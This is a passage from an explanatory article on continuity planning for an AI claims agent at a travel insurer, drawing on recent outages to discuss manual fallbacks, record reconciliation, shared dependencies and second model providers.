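People could phone instead of emailing, but they sometimes lacked the information they needed for the call. One wealth manager from Singapore, travelling in Malaysia, couldn't get the market updates he used to advise clients, so he had less to tell them when he got through. Delay itself could also do harm. At the clothing group PVH, some planned conversations about job cuts in Asia could not go ahead on Friday morning, according to a person familiar with the matter, so staff didn't know whether they were losing their jobs.

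Most organisations said their core systems kept running, according to a Reuters report in Channel Africa's *Faxes, phones* (2026). But the outage also disrupted police emergency calls and courts, AP reported in *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026).

Files saved on a laptop should still have opened, but Microsoft lists its online storage services, SharePoint and OneDrive, among those affected, along with Universal Print, which sends documents to printers through the cloud. A company that kept its manual procedures on SharePoint and planned to print them in an emergency could have been unable to open or print them. AWS recommends keeping offline copies, and at least one should be on paper.

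The FAA needed different fallbacks for aircraft on the ground and in the air. Holding departures is a safe stop because a parked aircraft can wait. Controllers had to bring down the aircraft already flying, using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. The ground stop helped them by keeping new flights out of the air, just as parking some driverless taxis early leaves more remote staff for those still on the road.

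Air traffic control has backup radios too. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) cites the FAA as saying that switching to one seldom takes more than 60 seconds in a typical frequency outage. But 17 centres had trouble at once, and a backup that covers one lost frequency may not be enough for that.

Airlines and other operators cancelled 12,462 flights on the day of the ground stop, although the FAA says the stop did not directly cause all of them. All the aircraft in the air landed safely, which is a more important test of the fallback than the number of cancellations.

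At Chase, the fallback was mostly to wait. The bank said customers still had access to their accounts and money, but some saw a message asking them to try again later. Customers of other banks could face delays in payments to or from Chase customers. This included payments through Zelle, a service used by many US banks, even though Zelle's own network was working fully.

### Reconciling the records afterwards

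Work done by hand leaves records in notebooks, chat messages and people's memories. Someone has to reconcile these with the main system by entering them and checking that nothing is missing or duplicated. Reconciliation can begin before the outage is completely over. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft was still monitoring the backlog of delayed email more than 30 hours after it started investigating.

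Delayed email can lead the travel insurer to pay the same bill twice. Suppose a hospital emails a request for payment on Thursday and hears nothing. It phones on Friday, and a handler promises £8,000. The email then arrives on Friday night, and the agent opens a new claim and proposes another £8,000. The payment software accepts each payment number only once, but it would accept the second payment because the new claim has a new number. The insurer also needs to compare the patient, hospital and treatment dates.

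Handlers should enter everything they decided by hand before the agent starts on the backlog, so that the late emails can be compared with those decisions. If the agent starts first, it may make new promises while the record of the old ones is still in someone's notebook.

A simple count then shows whether the records are roughly complete:

claims waiting = claims received − claims decided

After a day without the agent, the insurer has received 400 claims and decided 100, so 300 should be waiting. If the queue contains 304, there may be duplicates, or decisions that nobody entered. If it contains 297, some claims have probably gone missing. The count can be right by accident, because four lost claims and four duplicates would cancel out. Staff therefore need to match the claims one by one, at least for hospital cases and large payments.

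The continuity plan should include time for this. If a second handler spends five minutes checking each of the 100 manual decisions against the receipts and the payment record, the work takes a little over eight hours, so one day of manual work by four people creates about a day of checking for one of them.

Scribner reports that flight delays and cancellations continued after the ground stop ended, while airlines moved crews and aircraft back into position. The tolerable downtime for a service should include the time this recovery takes, because customers are still waiting.

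### When the fallback needs the same thing as the agent

On 13 November, a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into the swimming pool at Hotel Ling Bao, in the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne. The monitoring system detected the fault, but its alarm depended on email, and the warning never arrived. Paramedics checked more than 15 people, and five went to hospital, according to *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Register.

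Email was a shared dependency, meaning something that more than one system needs. Shared dependencies are easy to overlook because each warning looks like a separate precaution. A small business may have separate alarms for its freezer, its backups and suspicious logins, but if they all send email, it loses all of them when email fails. Microsoft's customers had a similar problem because the admin centre, where they would normally look up what was wrong, also had trouble during the outage.

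A fallback for an agent can fail in the same way. The table shows how this might happen at the travel insurer.

| Shared dependency | How it could stop both | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The agent and the handlers sign in through the same service | Emergency accounts that don't use it |
| Network | The agent and the handlers reach claims through the same office connection | A mobile connection that staff have tested |
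| Cloud | The agent, the claim files and the payment software run in the same data centre | Copies of urgent files and a payment route elsewhere |
| Model | The substitute product uses the same model under another name | Ask the supplier which model it uses |
| Messaging | The alert that should call in the handlers goes by email | A text message or phone call as well |

Some of these precautions create new risks. Copies of medical letters need protection, and emergency accounts attract thieves. The insurer might reasonably copy only open hospital cases and delete each copy once the case is closed.

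Dependencies outside the company are harder to remove. An account at another bank wouldn't help the insurer if the delay was at the hospital's bank. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, notes that the Microsoft outage also disrupted businesses that weren't Microsoft customers, and that recovery plans have to cover such dependencies.

A small overlap can make a large difference. Suppose the agent is down 1% of the time and the fallback fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent:

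both down = 1% × 5% = 0.05% of the time

Now suppose that a fifth of the agent's outages also disable the fallback, because both need the same login. In the other four-fifths, the fallback still fails 5% of the time:

both down = 1% × (20% + 80% × 5%) = 0.24% of the time

During an agent outage, the fallback fails 24% of the time, compared with 5% ordinarily. Over a year, this leaves about 21 hours with neither the agent nor the fallback, compared with just over four hours if their failures were independent.

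By the same calculation, if the insurer trained more handlers and cut the fallback's ordinary failure rate from 5% to 1%, the time with nothing working would fall only from 21 hours to about 18. If it instead halved the share of agent outages that also disable the fallback, to a tenth, the time would fall to about 13 hours. A separate login for the fallback may well cost less than the extra handlers.

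These percentages are invented, and few companies have had enough outages to measure their own. But the insurer can find many of the overlaps by running a drill on a copy of the system and switching off the shared login or the office network. Switching off only the agent would not reveal them.

Disaster-recovery tests need care. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists one among the causes organisations gave for the recent outages.

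### Using a second model provider

After the Microsoft outage, the analyst Paolo Pescatore told Reuters that firms needed several providers for services such as communication and data storage. The advice seems to apply to AI models too, but while a phone call can carry the same message as an email, a second model may reach a different decision on the same claim.

A second provider is most useful when an outage, a price rise or a permanent loss of access affects only the first. It helps much less if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company, or if the insurer sends requests to both through one piece of software and that software fails. In September, a company that used OpenAI with xAI as its fallback could have found both unavailable.

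An outage at a large provider may also sharply increase demand on the fallback, because many of the provider's customers will turn to the same few rivals, as Teams traffic moved to the email gateways. The insurer should therefore ask how much work the second provider guarantees to accept during a rival's outage, because an account that has only handled 20 test claims a day may not be allowed to process 400.

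Testing probably takes the most work. Preparing the 300 or so answers needed to check a 1% error limit takes one handler 12 working days. The insurer can reuse those answers to test later models with little extra work, but only while the policy rules stay the same. Staff must not keep adjusting the second model's instructions until it passes those 300 claims, because passing would then be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. The ten blind reassessments a day would supply 300 new cases every six weeks.

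Testing has to continue after the second model passes, because each provider updates its models and every change to the insurance policy now has to work with two sets of instructions. Slater-Robins says recovery plans have to cover prompts and configurations, so the insurer should keep its own copies of both sets of instructions.

A second model can be as accurate as the first and still disrupt the work around it. Suppose a handler must approve any payment above £1,000, and the first model proposes 40 of these a day. The second model tends to include disputed items and leave them for the reviewer to remove. If that pushes another 20 claims above £1,000, the handler has eight minutes for each instead of 12. A test of whether claims are covered could miss this problem.

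The insurer could find such problems early by sending the second model 5% of ordinary claims every day, which follows Gabrielson's advice on essential fallbacks. Staff would discover an expired login or a retired model within a day, and those who review the second model's proposals would learn how it usually handles claims. This would cost more than keeping an unused account, and the insurer would need permission to send medical letters to two companies.

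Whether a second provider is worthwhile depends mainly on how much of the work can wait. The travel insurer's four handlers can cope with a two-hour outage, so a second provider would add little unless an outage lasted several days. A company whose agent answers thousands of urgent requests an hour might need one within minutes, because it could never assemble enough people to take over.
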